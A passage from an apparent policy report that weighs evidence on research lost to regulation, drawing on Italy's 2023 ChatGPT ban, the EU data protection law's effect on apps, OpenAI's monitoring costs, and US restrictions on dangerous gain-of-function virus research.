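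The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky measured the effect of Italy's four-week interruption of ChatGPT in 2023 by comparing programmers in Italy with those in other European countries. Their results cover users of AI rather than its developers. In their first analysis, of about 8,000 people, Italian output fell by around half for two working days and then recovered as more people used tools to get around the block. In a later version with 36,000 people, experienced programmers did less on routine tasks, but the output of less experienced ones briefly rose.

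There is better evidence of lasting losses from privacy law. Rebecca Janssen and three other economists studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and found that about a third disappeared after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, while new launches fell by half. Many of the lost apps may have been little used or careless with people's data. A similar study of AI laws would have to examine what disappeared as well as how much.

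Companies can measure some of the burden of compliance themselves. For example, OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers, though this safeguard was voluntary. The estimate doesn't measure how much useful research the company gave up to provide the extra computing.

### When lost work is the purpose

Supporters of strict controls can reply that a rule against dangerous experiments is meant to stop some experiments. The White House made this argument in its July 2026 policy, calling some research too risky to do "domestically or abroad in any circumstance", as quoted by CIDRAP. Stopping a project that could start a pandemic is no loss if the danger outweighs what scientists would learn from it.

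Separating intended losses from unintended ones requires examining the projects that stopped. The NIH's reviewers had already judged nearly a dozen of the 40 or so suspended projects to be safe, which suggests that at least a quarter of the suspensions were unintended losses. But the reviewers worked for the institute that had funded the projects, so they may have been too lenient. A more convincing test would have outside experts rate the danger of a mix of stopped and continuing projects without knowing which were which.

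The term "gain of function" is a poor way to identify dangerous research. Godbold and colleagues found about 20,100 papers that used it in their title or abstract, and only 145 of them, or 0.7%, appeared to concern dangerous research. Of those, 59 were reviews or policy papers, and more than half of the 86 experimental papers were about drug resistance. In 62 other experiments, scientists had given a microbe a harmful ability by adding a gene from another species, but only about a dozen of the papers used the term in their title or abstract. An official who searched grants for the term would delay a lot of harmless research and still overlook some that needed closer review.

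A ban on experiments that make flu more contagious could also deter scientists from proposing harmless research it was never meant to cover, such as new tests for tuberculosis. Godbold and colleagues think scientists are probably hesitating to submit important proposals, but they did not measure this. The NIH could do so by comparing applications in fields close to the ban with those in more distant ones.

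Whether a restriction still works when research moves elsewhere depends on what it is meant to prevent. Bush's policy was meant to keep federal money from encouraging the destruction of more embryos, so it could succeed even if scientists continued with private donations. But moving a dangerous virus experiment to a private laboratory or another country does not remove the danger, because an outbreak there could still spread to the United States. If the new laboratory is less careful, a ban could both reduce American research and increase the risk of a pandemic.
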